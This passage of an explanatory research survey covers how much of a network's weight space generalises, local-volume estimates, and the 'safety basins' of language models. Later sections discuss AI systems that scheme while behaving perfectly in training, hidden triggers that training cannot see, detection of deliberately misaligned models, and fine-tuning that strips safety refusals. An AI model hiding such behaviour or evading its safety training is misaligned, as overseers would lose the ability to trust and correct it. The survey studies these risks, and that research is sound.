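If the estimates were exactly right, the walk would spend equal time at every pair of scores. With ten coins, for example, 252 sequences have five heads and 210 have six. The walk accepts every proposed move from five heads to six but only 83% of those from six to five, which offsets the larger number of sequences with five heads. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate. As f shrinks, the corrections get smaller.

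To save time, the researchers ran four or six walks at once, each in its own range of scores. Neighbouring ranges overlapped, and the walks occasionally swapped networks in the overlap. The longest run still took 645 hours (about 27 days), with nearly a billion proposed changes per walk.

To test the volume hypothesis, we fix A at its maximum, so that only networks with no training errors count, and look at how g varies with test accuracy Q. The curve peaks at the test accuracy that the most fitting networks have, and it falls so steeply on both sides that a random fitting network almost certainly scores close to the peak. The method gives ln g only up to an unknown constant, so it can compare the number of networks at two accuracies but can't give the total number that fit. If ln g is 23 lower at one accuracy than at another, about one ten-billionth as many networks have the first accuracy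 as the second.

### What the typical fitting network scores

The smallest network in the study has one layer that scans the image for local patterns, followed by 64 hidden neurons. The tasks were to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and types of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with ten classes in each. The table shows accuracy on new images for the typical network that fits the training data, for networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, and for networks trained by SGD. Guessing would score 10%.

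| Task | Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With 30 training images, most networks that fit the data generalise badly, and gradient descent finds ones that are twice as accurate. On digits, the lead of full-batch gradient descent falls from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5 as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that volume explains more as data accumulate. There are exceptions, such as a network with an extra layer, where the lead on digits grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

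The trend also depends on whether we measure the lead in percentage points or as a ratio of errors. On digits, the typical fitting network makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grows by this measure. On clothing the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4, and it also falls on both tasks if we compare with SGD. The evidence that the advantage is disappearing is therefore weaker than it looks in percentage points, and 600 images are too few to show where the trend ends.

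In these experiments, full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of task, network and amount of data. Its good solutions therefore don't come from the noise that small batches add to SGD, which many explanations of implicit bias rely on.

Pakman's team call the networks that gradient descent finds atypical, but didn't estimate how rare they are. To keep the computation manageable, they estimated the density only within a band of test accuracies ten points wide around each peak. A network trained on 30 digits has a test accuracy of 58.7%, which is far outside that band.

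### Why more data narrows the peak

The curves bend more sharply at the peak as the training set grows, for every network and both tasks. Near its peak, ln g looks like an upside-down parabola with curvature c, so the accuracies of random networks that fit the training data roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√c. Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves the spread. This concentration comes from increasing the number of training examples while the number of weights stays the same.

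A simple calculation shows why this should happen. A network with error rate ε gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n. If μ₀(ε) is the share of all random networks with that error rate, the share of those that also fit the data is, on average, proportional to

μ₀(ε) × (1 − ε)^n.

Each training example multiplies the odds that a fitting network is wrong 10% of the time, rather than 20%, by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. That comes to a factor of 34 after 30 examples and about 5 × 10^30 after 600. If networks with the 20% error rate are 10^20 times as common to begin with, they still make up nearly all the fitting networks after 30 examples, but almost none after 600. The same formula gives the narrowing, since the second factor adds n/(1 − ε)² to the curvature of the logarithm at error rate ε.

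Concentration by itself doesn't favour the volume hypothesis. With 30 training digits, nearly all networks that fit the data have a test accuracy of about 28.5%, so a randomly chosen one would almost certainly generalise poorly. More data helps because it raises the accuracy around which the networks concentrate.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* turns this sort of reasoning into a guarantee. Suppose a random network computes exactly the right function with probability p. Settings that do so always fit, so the fitting region has a probability of at least p. Settings with an error rate above ε fit with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, averaged over training sets. The expected share of bad networks among those that fit is therefore at most

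(1 − ε)^n / p.

If the probability p of the right function is 2^−100 and "bad" means wrong more than 5% of the time, the bound guarantees nothing at 1,000 examples, because it is above 1. With 1,400 examples at most 8% of the fitting volume is bad, and with 1,500 at most 0.05%. The bound depends on p, which is larger for simple functions, and the number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. If the right function were as improbable as the behaviour of the trained Pythia 31M, at one in 10^360,000,000, the same bound would require about 16 billion examples.

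In the theorem of Yoshida and colleagues, the error reaches exactly zero for a geometric reason. Each training example is an equation that the weights must satisfy. A new equation lowers the dimension of any part of the fitting set that doesn't already agree with the teacher everywhere, much as a plane cuts a solid down to a flat slice. After enough examples, the fitting weights that disagree with the teacher form a set of lower dimension than those that agree, so they have zero volume. For linear regression with d weights, only one setting matches the teacher, and the theorem needs d + 1 examples to guarantee zero error.

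The proof requires every training label to be correct. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) study random networks that fit training data with some wrong labels. They find *tempered* overfitting, meaning that the error on new data stays above the lowest possible level but is lower than guessing would give.

### Density estimates that favour the volume hypothesis

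Two related studies found that randomly chosen weight settings that fit the training data generalise better than trained ones. The first, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), applied the Wang-Landau algorithm to small networks that had to tell apart two interlocking spirals of points. There were 40 training points, and each weight could take any value within a fixed range. Zhang trained 100 networks for each of eight combinations of network size and training time. Their average accuracy on new points was between 71% and 78%, compared with between 83% and 87% for random settings with the same training loss.

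Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the comparison to other tasks. For larger networks, they replaced random changes to the weights with simulated molecular motion, which can move all the weights at once. The simulation treats the weights as the coordinates of atoms and the loss as their energy.

| Task | Weights | Training examples | Typical setting compared with SGD at equal training loss |
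|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals (smallest network) | 116 | 40 | Much better |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 362 | 250 | Better |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 43,604 | 2,500 | Better |
| Electrical property of polymers | 38,501 | about 450 | Slightly better or equal |

The last task uses a language model that reads chemical formulas. The researchers kept the trained language model fixed and sampled only the weights of the small network that turns its output into a prediction, so the result is only weak evidence about how much of weight space good language models occupy.

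The amount of data, which Pakman's team give as the reason for the conflict with Peleg and Hein, can't fully explain it, because the spiral experiments used 40 examples, hardly more than Peleg and Hein's 32. However, 40 points may constrain a function of two coordinates much more than 32 images constrain a function of several hundred pixels. The studies also compare different networks. Zhang's and Yang's studies compare networks with equally low training loss, which excludes those that only just get the training examples right. Most of the networks that Guess and Check finds are of this excluded kind. Differences in loss don't fully explain the conflict either. When Peleg and Hein stopped well-initialised SGD early, so that its losses resembled those of the guessed networks, it still generalised better at equal loss.

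If Yang and colleagues are right about these tasks, most of the low-loss volume generalises, but SGD tends to end up in a part that generalises less well. This supports the volume hypothesis as a claim about parameter space, but counts against the idea that SGD samples that space in proportion to volume. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD instead finds networks that generalise better than the typical network that fits the training data. In both cases, inferring the trained network's accuracy from the most common accuracy among fitting networks would have given the wrong answer.

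### Width and depth

Several of these studies varied the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer) or depth (the number of layers). The effect on random networks that fit the training data differs between studies.

| Study | Setting | Effect of width | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Two spirals, 40 points | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Two-class images, up to 32 examples | About the same | Worse |
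| Pakman and colleagues | Ten-class images, up to 600 examples | Usually slightly better | Mixed |

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but not when found by Guess and Check, and the chance that a random network fitted the data hardly changed with width. They attribute the improvement to SGD, which finds boundaries farther from the training images when the network is wide. Adding depth made random networks generalise worse and trained ones worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attribute that effect to the architecture. They don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when there is plenty of data.

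Yang and colleagues found that the typical setting's lead over trained networks shrinks as the networks get wider. They tested networks between 30 and 1,000 neurons wide on a version of the spiral task with 250 training examples. The lead had disappeared by a width of 1,000, where the network had over a million weights.

In *matrix factorisation*, the learner has partial information about a table of numbers, or matrix, and models the table as a product of several other matrices. For this simple family of models, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that Guess and Check generalises worse as the factors become wider and better as the number of factors (the depth) increases. They believe matrix factorisation is the first standard setting in which anyone has proved Guess and Check inferior to gradient descent. Their theorems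 also cover factorisations with a non-linear function between the factors.

A table with two rows and two columns shows why width and depth might have opposite effects. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second starts with 3. If the table has *rank one*, so that each row is a multiple of the other, the missing number must be 6. Suppose we then multiply random factors and keep only the products that match the three known numbers. With two very wide factors, each entry in the product is a sum of many random terms. The four entries then behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing three of them gives us almost no information about the fourth. With a long chain of narrow factors, one direction usually grows much faster than the others and dominates the product. The table is then close to rank one, and the missing number is near 6.

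So whether most fitting settings generalise can depend on the architecture, even for the same task. In the narrow, deep case, weight settings that fit the data tend to produce rank-one tables, and the true table in this task happens to have rank one. If it didn't, the same tendency would favour a wrong answer.

### How minima change with the amount of data

The density of states adds up all the fitting weight settings with a given accuracy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* instead examines single *minima*, the low-loss regions around trained networks. It estimates a region's size from how far the weights can move in random directions before the training loss exceeds a threshold.

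The researchers trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 handwritten digits, then measured the size of each resulting minimum using only the loss on the smallest training set. The network trained on 60,000 digits also fits those 60, so training on the 60 could in principle have found it. But that training always ends at a network that scores about 67%, compared with about 98% for the one trained on all the data. The better network's minimum is far smaller. With few examples, a large minimum therefore doesn't indicate good generalisation, and the best solutions exist but are too small for training to find.

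More data changes this by shrinking the minima at different rates. The large minima that generalise badly soon stop fitting the training data, until a minimum that used to be relatively small is the largest one left. This agrees with the density of states, where more examples move the peak towards networks that generalise better.

For one network trained to recognise digits, the farthest the weights could move was proportional to D^−0.18, where D is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data therefore makes the minimum that training finds about a third narrower. In a network with 10,000 weights, that would divide the minimum's volume by roughly 10^1800. Similar power laws held for other image tasks, and the distance shrank faster with added data when the images were photographs.

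The pattern was less regular on two other tasks, spiral classification and arithmetic with remainders. With enough data, training sometimes ended in a minimum smaller than others that also fitted the training data. This need not contradict the volume hypothesis, because many small minima of the same kind can have a large total volume. Pakman defines the hypothesis by that total, whereas *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* takes it to mean that gradient descent favours large minima.

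In the arithmetic task, too, the network generalised better as the volume of its minimum shrank. The researchers trained it on about a third of the possible examples and extended training from 500 passes through the data to 5,000. The training loss hardly changed, but accuracy on new problems rose sharply while the volume steadily fell. Researchers call such delayed generalisation *grokking*. The final network uses a simple method based on the cyclic structure of the problem, but small changes to its weights spoil it.

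### From test accuracy to motives

In all these experiments, generalising well means answering correctly on new examples of the same kind. That doesn't imply behaving well in situations unlike the training data, such as when a system could escape oversight.

Pakman and colleagues test the volume hypothesis but also raise a more basic objection to it. The training set alone doesn't determine which networks "generalise well", since this also depends on the test data. For example, suppose all the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. Some fitting networks recognise the animals and others recognise the background. Both groups generalise to new photographs of the same kind, but only the first generalises to photographs of cows on a beach. The fitting region and its volume stay the same, but the share of it that generalises could be nearly 100% on one test and nearly zero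 on the other. Pakman and colleagues regard simplicity bias as more fundamental because a network's tendency towards simple functions doesn't depend on the test.

An "almost all" claim about networks that fit the training data therefore has to specify the test as well as the space and the measure. The usual test can't rule out scheming, because a schemer that behaves perfectly on anything that looks like training could have the same A and Q as an honest system, and g(A, Q) would count the two together.

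The Wang-Landau algorithm could separate them if researchers had a different test to use in place of Q. With a small network, they could use training images on which two rules give the same answer, such as one based on the animal and one based on the background, and count how many of the networks that fit these images follow each rule when the two conflict. That would show which rule takes up more of the volume, and training the network on the same images would show whether gradient descent leads to the same rule. Testing for motives this way is difficult because researchers would need a test that a schemer wouldn't recognise as a test.

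The theorem of Yoshida and colleagues seems to avoid this problem. Given enough examples, a random network that fits them exactly matches the teacher on every possible input, including inputs the data source never produces. The functions in the theorem are *analytic*, which roughly means that their behaviour in any small region determines their behaviour everywhere. An exact fit to enough examples therefore rules out any hidden misbehaviour the teacher doesn't share.

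This guarantee depends on the fit being perfect. Consider the analytic function

1 / (1 + e^(−100(x − 2))).

This function is below 4 × 10^−44 whenever x is at most 1, and practically 1 when x is 3. If all the training examples have x below 1, it differs from zero on them by too little to affect training in practice. A network with a hidden trigger could similarly look the same in training as one without it. Yoshida and colleagues also prove a result for weights that fit almost perfectly, but it limits only the average error on data from the original source. An output that changes only when x is near 3 would have almost no effect on that average.

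The small size of the networks tested is another obstacle. The largest network in Yang's density estimates has slightly more than a million weights, and the largest in Pakman's has 151,862. The biggest current systems have more than a million times as many. Large language models also don't fit their training data perfectly, because several different words could continue most sentences. For such a model, the settings that "fit" have to include all those with a loss below some chosen threshold, and the choice of threshold could change which behaviours dominate.

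Language models train on far more data than these small networks, which might make volume matter more for them, but they may still see very little data that bears on a particular behaviour. A model could read trillions of words and encounter hardly any examples in which it has a real opportunity to take power and receives feedback on its choice. For behaviour in such situations, the experiments with 30 images may be the closer comparison. In those experiments, the typical network that fit the data was a poor guide to the trained one, and the optimiser made most of the difference.

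## What random directions from a trained network show and miss

Density estimates and Guess and Check only work for small networks. For larger networks, researchers can start with trained weights, change them in a random direction, and measure how far they can go before the network's behaviour changes. Some have used this to estimate how much of the surrounding parameter space produces the same behaviour, and others to test how much a model's weights can change before its safety training fails.

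### How to estimate a local volume

To estimate a trained network's local volume, Scherlis and Belrose must define when a changed network still behaves nearly the same. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a language model, they calculate the divergence between the original and changed networks' probabilities for the next word, then average it over a sample of text. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats, about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time.

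The basic method comes from Huang's team, who used it on small networks in 2020.

1. Start at the trained weights and draw a direction at random, with all directions equally likely.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the behaviour has changed by the cutoff amount.
3. Raise r to the power N, the number of weights.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions.

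For a ball of radius 3, r = 3 in every direction, so the result is 3^N times the volume of the unit ball, which is correct. Any other shape can be divided into very thin cones that start at the trained network. A cone of length r has a volume proportional to r^N, so the average over all directions gives the exact volume.

The method counts only points that can be reached in a straight line from the trained network without crossing the cutoff. It leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere, such as copies with their neurons in a different order, but these hardly change the exponent of the total. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be reordered in about 10^2568 ways, so 40 such layers would change the exponent by only about 100,000, while the exponents for language models run to hundreds of millions.

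To keep the volume finite, Scherlis and Belrose replace r^N with the amount of the initial Gaussian distribution that lies along the direction, up to distance r. The resulting volume is the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in the region.

### Why typical directions give the wrong volume

In practice, the estimate is usually far too low. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions might extend 1 from its centre along 500 of its axes and 10 along the other 500. Its volume is then the product of these lengths, 10^500, times the volume of the unit ball.

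If an ellipsoid has axis lengths Rᵢ, the distance r to its surface in the direction u (a vector of length 1) satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + u₂²/R₂² + … + u_N²/R_N².

A random direction in 1,000 dimensions has about half its squared length along the short axes and half along the long ones. So 1/r² is close to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.505, and r is about 1.41. Raising r to the power of 1,000 gives 10^148, which is too small by a factor of 10^352.

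In general, the typical value of r² is the *harmonic mean* of the squared axis lengths (the reciprocal of their average reciprocal), which is 1.98 here. The volume depends on their *geometric mean* (the Nth root of their product), which is 10. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and short axes lower it much more.

Most of the ellipsoid's volume lies in directions that random sampling never finds.

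| | Typical random direction | Direction of a typical point in the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length along the long axes | 50% | 99% |
| Distance to the surface | 1.41 | 7.1 |
| That distance to the power of 1,000 | 10^148 | 10^852 |

Only about one random direction in 10^353 is so closely aligned with the long axes, but these rare directions account for nearly all of the average. The samples don't reveal the problem, because their values of r^1000 usually differ by a factor of only around 10^10, while all of them are hundreds of orders of magnitude too low. With 31 million dimensions and the same proportions, the error would be about 11 million orders of magnitude.

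Because r is raised to such a high power, the largest sample also usually determines most of the estimate. In a 31-million-dimensional space, if r is 1% larger in one direction than in the others, r^N is about 10^134,000 times as large in that direction. Scherlis and Belrose found that even for a network with 4,810 weights, the estimate was very close to the largest single sample.

When the estimate is wrong, it is almost always too low. An average of positive numbers with expected value V has at most a one in 10^m chance of being 10^m times V or more. The estimate is therefore a very safe lower bound, and if two versions of the method disagree, the larger answer is almost certainly closer to the truth.

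Scherlis and Belrose use this to test a correction called *importance sampling*. They draw directions that favour the longer axes, then divide each result by a factor that compensates for the uneven sampling. For the ellipsoid, one would draw an ordinary random direction u, multiply its coordinates on the long axes by √10, and divide those on the short axes by √10. If v is the resulting vector and r the distance to the surface in its direction, the corrected sample is

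(r / |v|)^1000.

For this ellipsoid r is always √10 × |v|, so every sample gives exactly 10^500.

Nobody knows the long axes of a real network's region in advance, but training gives a hint about them. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. A weight with small gradients can probably move a long way without much effect, so Scherlis and Belrose stretch their random directions along such weights. Stretching raised the estimate for Pythia 31M well above almost all the uncorrected samples, so drawing more unstretched directions would not have had the same effect. On the network with 4,810 weights, a correction based on the full table of curvatures surprisingly worked much worse than one that treated each weight separately.

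### The volumes of trained networks

The figure of one in 10^360,000,000 comes from the corrected estimate for Pythia 31M. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The estimate is a lower bound, so the true probability could be higher by a factor with millions of digits.

The estimate can also be read as an information content of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. That is suspiciously high, because computers often store weights in 16 bits each with little effect on behaviour. Either the trained weights are often far larger than the initial distribution would produce, or the estimate is still much too low, or both.

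During Pythia's training, the local volume dropped quickly at first and then kept shrinking smoothly. This fits the interpretation of local volume in terms of information, since a network that has learned more takes more bits to specify.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two versions of an image network with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally on CIFAR-10 photographs. The other was "poisoned" by an extra loss term that rewarded bad answers on a separate set of images. For much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, perhaps because the extra term slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps it began to overfit, and its volume fell below the ordinary network's. The difference also appeared on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

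*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found the same with a different kind of poisoning, mislabelled training images. Networks that had learned the wrong labels were usually in smaller minima, even when there were only about 3% as many mislabelled images as correct ones. But training on more correctly labelled images also leads to smaller minima, so a small volume does not imply bad generalisation. Local volume seems to reflect how much a network has learned, whether or not what it learned is useful.

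The bias also makes it risky to compare two estimates. A ball of radius √10 has the same volume as the ellipsoid, 10^500 times the unit ball, but the uncorrected method would give 10^500 for the ball and about 10^148 for the ellipsoid. A measured gap between two networks could therefore come from the shapes of their regions rather than their volumes. The rankings in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, however, did not depend on any single direction. For digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, every random direction reached farther from the networks trained on little data than any direction did from the networks trained on all of it.

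Singular learning theory's local learning coefficient λ describes a different property of the same region, namely how quickly its volume V shrinks as the cutoff c gets stricter:

V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ for small c.

For an ordinary bowl-shaped region, λ is N/2, so in 1,000 dimensions halving the cutoff divides the volume by 2^500. The ellipsoid and the unit ball both have λ = 500, although one has 10^500 times the volume of the other, because λ leaves out the constant factor in the volume. As the cutoff approaches zero, a difference in λ eventually outweighs any difference in the constants, but at a practical cutoff the constants may matter more. Scherlis and Belrose measured a slope of about N/2 for Pythia, which is higher than studies of λ usually find. They think this is either because they measured KL divergence instead of training loss or because the Gaussian measure limits how much flat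 directions can contribute.

Later work at EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose did their research, made local volume look less useful. Researchers trained networks with different types of neuron to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Volume generally fell during training, but it did not predict how well the networks learned. Networks with ReLU neurons and those with GELU neurons, a smoother variant, had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks eventually generalised.

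Scherlis and Belrose hoped local volume might help detect scheming, on the theory that a network with hidden plans needs more machinery. EleutherAI tested this on POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding random noise to a model's internal activations changed the behaviour of misaligned models more than that of aligned ones, as the benchmark's creators had found. Adding random noise to the weights changed the behaviour of misaligned models slightly less, and was a mediocre way to tell the two apart. EleutherAI also tried using local volume to flag unusual inputs. The simplest version rated an unusual input as more suspicious than a normal one 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while several other methods scored about 75%. EleutherAI has no plans to continue this line of research.

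The POSER result is evidence against the idea that misaligned networks are easy to recognise by their small local volumes. It doesn't show that misaligned networks fill more of parameter space, because it covers only the regions around a few models that researchers deliberately trained, while the counting argument depends on the total volume of all schemers that fit the training data.

### Safety basins

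Random directions also miss unusually short axes. In a network with 7 billion weights, a random direction has about one seven-billionth of its squared length along any given axis. An axis would have to be about 80,000 times shorter than all the others to reduce the typical distance by 30%. These short axes matter most for safety because a small change along them does the most damage.

Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced the term *safety basin* in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They moved the weights of four open language models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in random directions and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each changed model failed to refuse. All four models kept refusing up to some distance and then abruptly stopped, though they still wrote fluent text. Scores on questions about mathematics, history and policy declined more gradually.

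The flat region surprised the researchers because earlier work had shown that *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples, can easily undo a model's safety training. This had suggested that even a small change to a safe model's weights, in any direction, would make it unsafe.

Peng and colleagues scored the basin by averaging a model's safety over random changes of up to half the size of its weights. LLaMA 2 scored higher than Vicuna, and after the same fine-tuning on harmful data, it complied with slightly fewer harmful requests. But both models complied with at least 85% of the requests, so a high score gave little protection.

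In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Scores stayed the same or nearly the same inside a basin and collapsed outside it. Larger models had larger basins. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights had no clear basin, and the basin of the 32-billion version was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion version.

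The flatness depends partly on the researchers' choice to mark each answer as either right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. When they instead measured the probabilities that the model gave to its answers, performance declined smoothly with distance. Within the basin, the model often worded its refusals differently but still refused, so the network's behaviour can change while its score stays constant.

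Chen and colleagues tested how general the basin is by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B many times and counting how often its safety score stayed exactly the same. They concluded with 99% confidence that the score stays the same in more than 90% of all directions at a noise scale of 0.01 per weight, and in more than 65% at a scale of 0.02. These scales may not be reliable, because in another of their experiments the score stayed constant only up to 0.001.

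The method is sound in any number of dimensions. If about 50 random directions in a row preserve the network's score, we can be 99% confident that more than 90% of all directions do. In the same way, people can estimate the share of red balls in an urn without knowing how many balls it contains.

### What a percentage of directions leaves out

A result that holds for 90% of random directions may not hold for a particular one, such as the direction in which training moves the weights. In 7 billion dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10^15,000,000 has a cosine above 0.1 with a given direction. In practice, a random sample will therefore never include a direction even roughly similar to the one training takes, and the measured percentage would be the same if all the directions near it were disastrous.

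More samples would not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues sampled 100,000 directions. Even if the model had kept its safety score along all of them, this would have shown only that it does so along at least 99.995% of directions, and the rest could still include every direction that fine-tuning takes.

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction, adjusting it step by step while keeping its length equal to that of a typical random one. Moving the weights along it destroyed every ability they tested in all three models, even at the smallest distance they tried. They compare such directions to adversarial examples, which are also rare among random changes but very close to the original input.

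The directions of real fine-tuning lie between these extremes. Chen and colleagues rescaled several of them to the same length and tested Qwen2.5-7B along each. The direction of its developers' own further training, which used data similar to the original, was about as safe as a random one. The direction of fine-tuning on a different set of ordinary instructions had a narrower basin. Along the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived. A further test used fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, which other researchers had found can make a model give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. That direction had a much narrower safety basin than the direction of fine-tuning on secure code, but an equally wide basin for general knowledge.

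Fine-tuning often moves a network a much shorter distance than the basin's width. Noise of 0.003 per weight moves a network with 7 billion weights by about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251. By the thin-shell calculation, nearly every draw of the noise moves it almost exactly this far. Chen and colleagues treat 251 as the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
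| To the developers' version for long documents | 152 |
| To the base model, before alignment training | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.07 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from these distances that common kinds of fine-tuning stay inside the basin. But the basin's radius is 251 in most directions, not all, so a shorter step can still leave it. The base model, which has not yet learned to answer as an assistant or refuse harmful requests, is only 26 away. Moving that distance toward it undoes all the alignment training, even though a random step almost ten times as long usually leaves the refusals intact.

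A theorem shows how little a basin guarantees in the worst direction. Suppose a model has an average safety score of p when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to its weights. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance Δ in any direction, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Δ/σ),

where Φ is again the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a given value. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, this keeps the score above 50% only if Δ is less than 0.0038. That is about 65,000 times shorter than the basin's radius, and all the fine-tuning runs in the table went farther.

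Chen and colleagues also argue that random noise should do at least as much damage as benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve a model. Their own measurements contradict this once we account for how far the weights moved. They trained a network with 127 million weights on web pages and tracked its loss on such text. Random noise that moved the weights by about 113 raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning on mathematical texts moved the weights by only about 1.1 but raised the loss to 4.27.

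Chen and colleagues trained another copy of this network with noise in its weights throughout, which widened its basin. When fine-tuning on mathematical texts moved this copy's weights by the same amount, its loss rose only from 3.11 to 3.29. Making a network more robust to random changes can therefore also make it more robust to training, even though the width of its basin does not show how far training can safely go.

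### How fine-tuning reaches the sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument that high dimensions should protect a model's safety training from fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Safety appears to depend on a small number of sensitive directions. In one experiment the paper cites, changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would almost entirely miss the sensitive directions.

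They prove this for random steps. For a step of length η in n dimensions, the expected loss of safety is approximately

η²/(2n) × (the sum of the curvatures in all directions),

where the curvature in a direction measures how quickly safety declines as the weights move along it. Suppose that ten directions out of 7 billion are equally sensitive and the rest do not matter. A random step then does only one 700-millionth of the damage of an equally long step within those ten directions. To do the same damage, it would have to be about 26,000 times as long.

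Springer and colleagues say this argument offers "false reassurance" because fine-tuning follows the gradient of a particular task rather than a random direction. The gradient changes as training proceeds, so even if the first step is perpendicular to every sensitive direction, later steps may not be.

Two weights are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that x has no effect on safety, that y does, and that the loss for the new task is

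L = −x − kxy,

where k is a small constant. At the start, x and y are both 0, and the gradient has no component along y, so training begins by increasing x alone. But once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the loss. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about kt²/2. If the loss of safety is λy²/2, where λ is the curvature along y, it comes to

λk²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. At first the damage is too small to notice, and then it grows quickly.

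Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, also with a fourth power, for the early part of training. Their proof assumes that safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, that training starts almost perpendicular to them, and that the curvature of the new task's loss then turns training towards them. They describe the loss of safety as inevitable under these conditions. In the two-weight example, though, no damage occurs if k is zero, and they found that calculating the corresponding quantity for a real language model would take too much computation. Nobody yet knows how often the third condition holds.

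Their experiments support other parts of the account. They fine-tuned two small language models on seven sets of data, some ordinary, some harmful, and some that looked harmless but contained bad advice. All seven made the models more harmful. When they trained all the weights, the most damaging data usually produced weight changes that overlapped more with the sensitive directions. This pattern disappeared when they used a common shortcut that restricts how the weights can change.

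Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also found that a few directions matter most. On average, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for refusing harmful requests, compared with 27% for answering science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals much more than it weakened the science answers. This happened even when the researchers chose examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, as one would expect if the direction of the first step poorly predicts where training ends up. The models still had internal signals that favoured refusal, and a small amount of safety training largely restored their refusals.

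One response is to restrict the directions in which fine-tuning can move the weights. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the *alignment direction*, which runs from a model's weights before safety training to its weights after. They found that safety survives fairly large movements along this line but declines quickly in the directions of harmful fine-tuning, which are almost perpendicular to it. They conclude from this that perpendicular movement endangers safety.

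That cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. The average cosine with it was 0.0085 for their random directions and 0.0006 for the harmful ones, so in both cases more than 99.99% of the squared length was perpendicular. Yet Peng's team found that moderate random changes are safe, so the dangerous directions must be a small minority of the perpendicular ones.

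The method still worked. Yang and colleagues penalized movement perpendicular to the alignment direction while fine-tuning a model on data with varying amounts of harmful material. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 4.1%, while accuracy on the intended task stayed between 83% and 84%. The penalty probably helped because it kept movement small in almost every direction, including the few that matter for safety.
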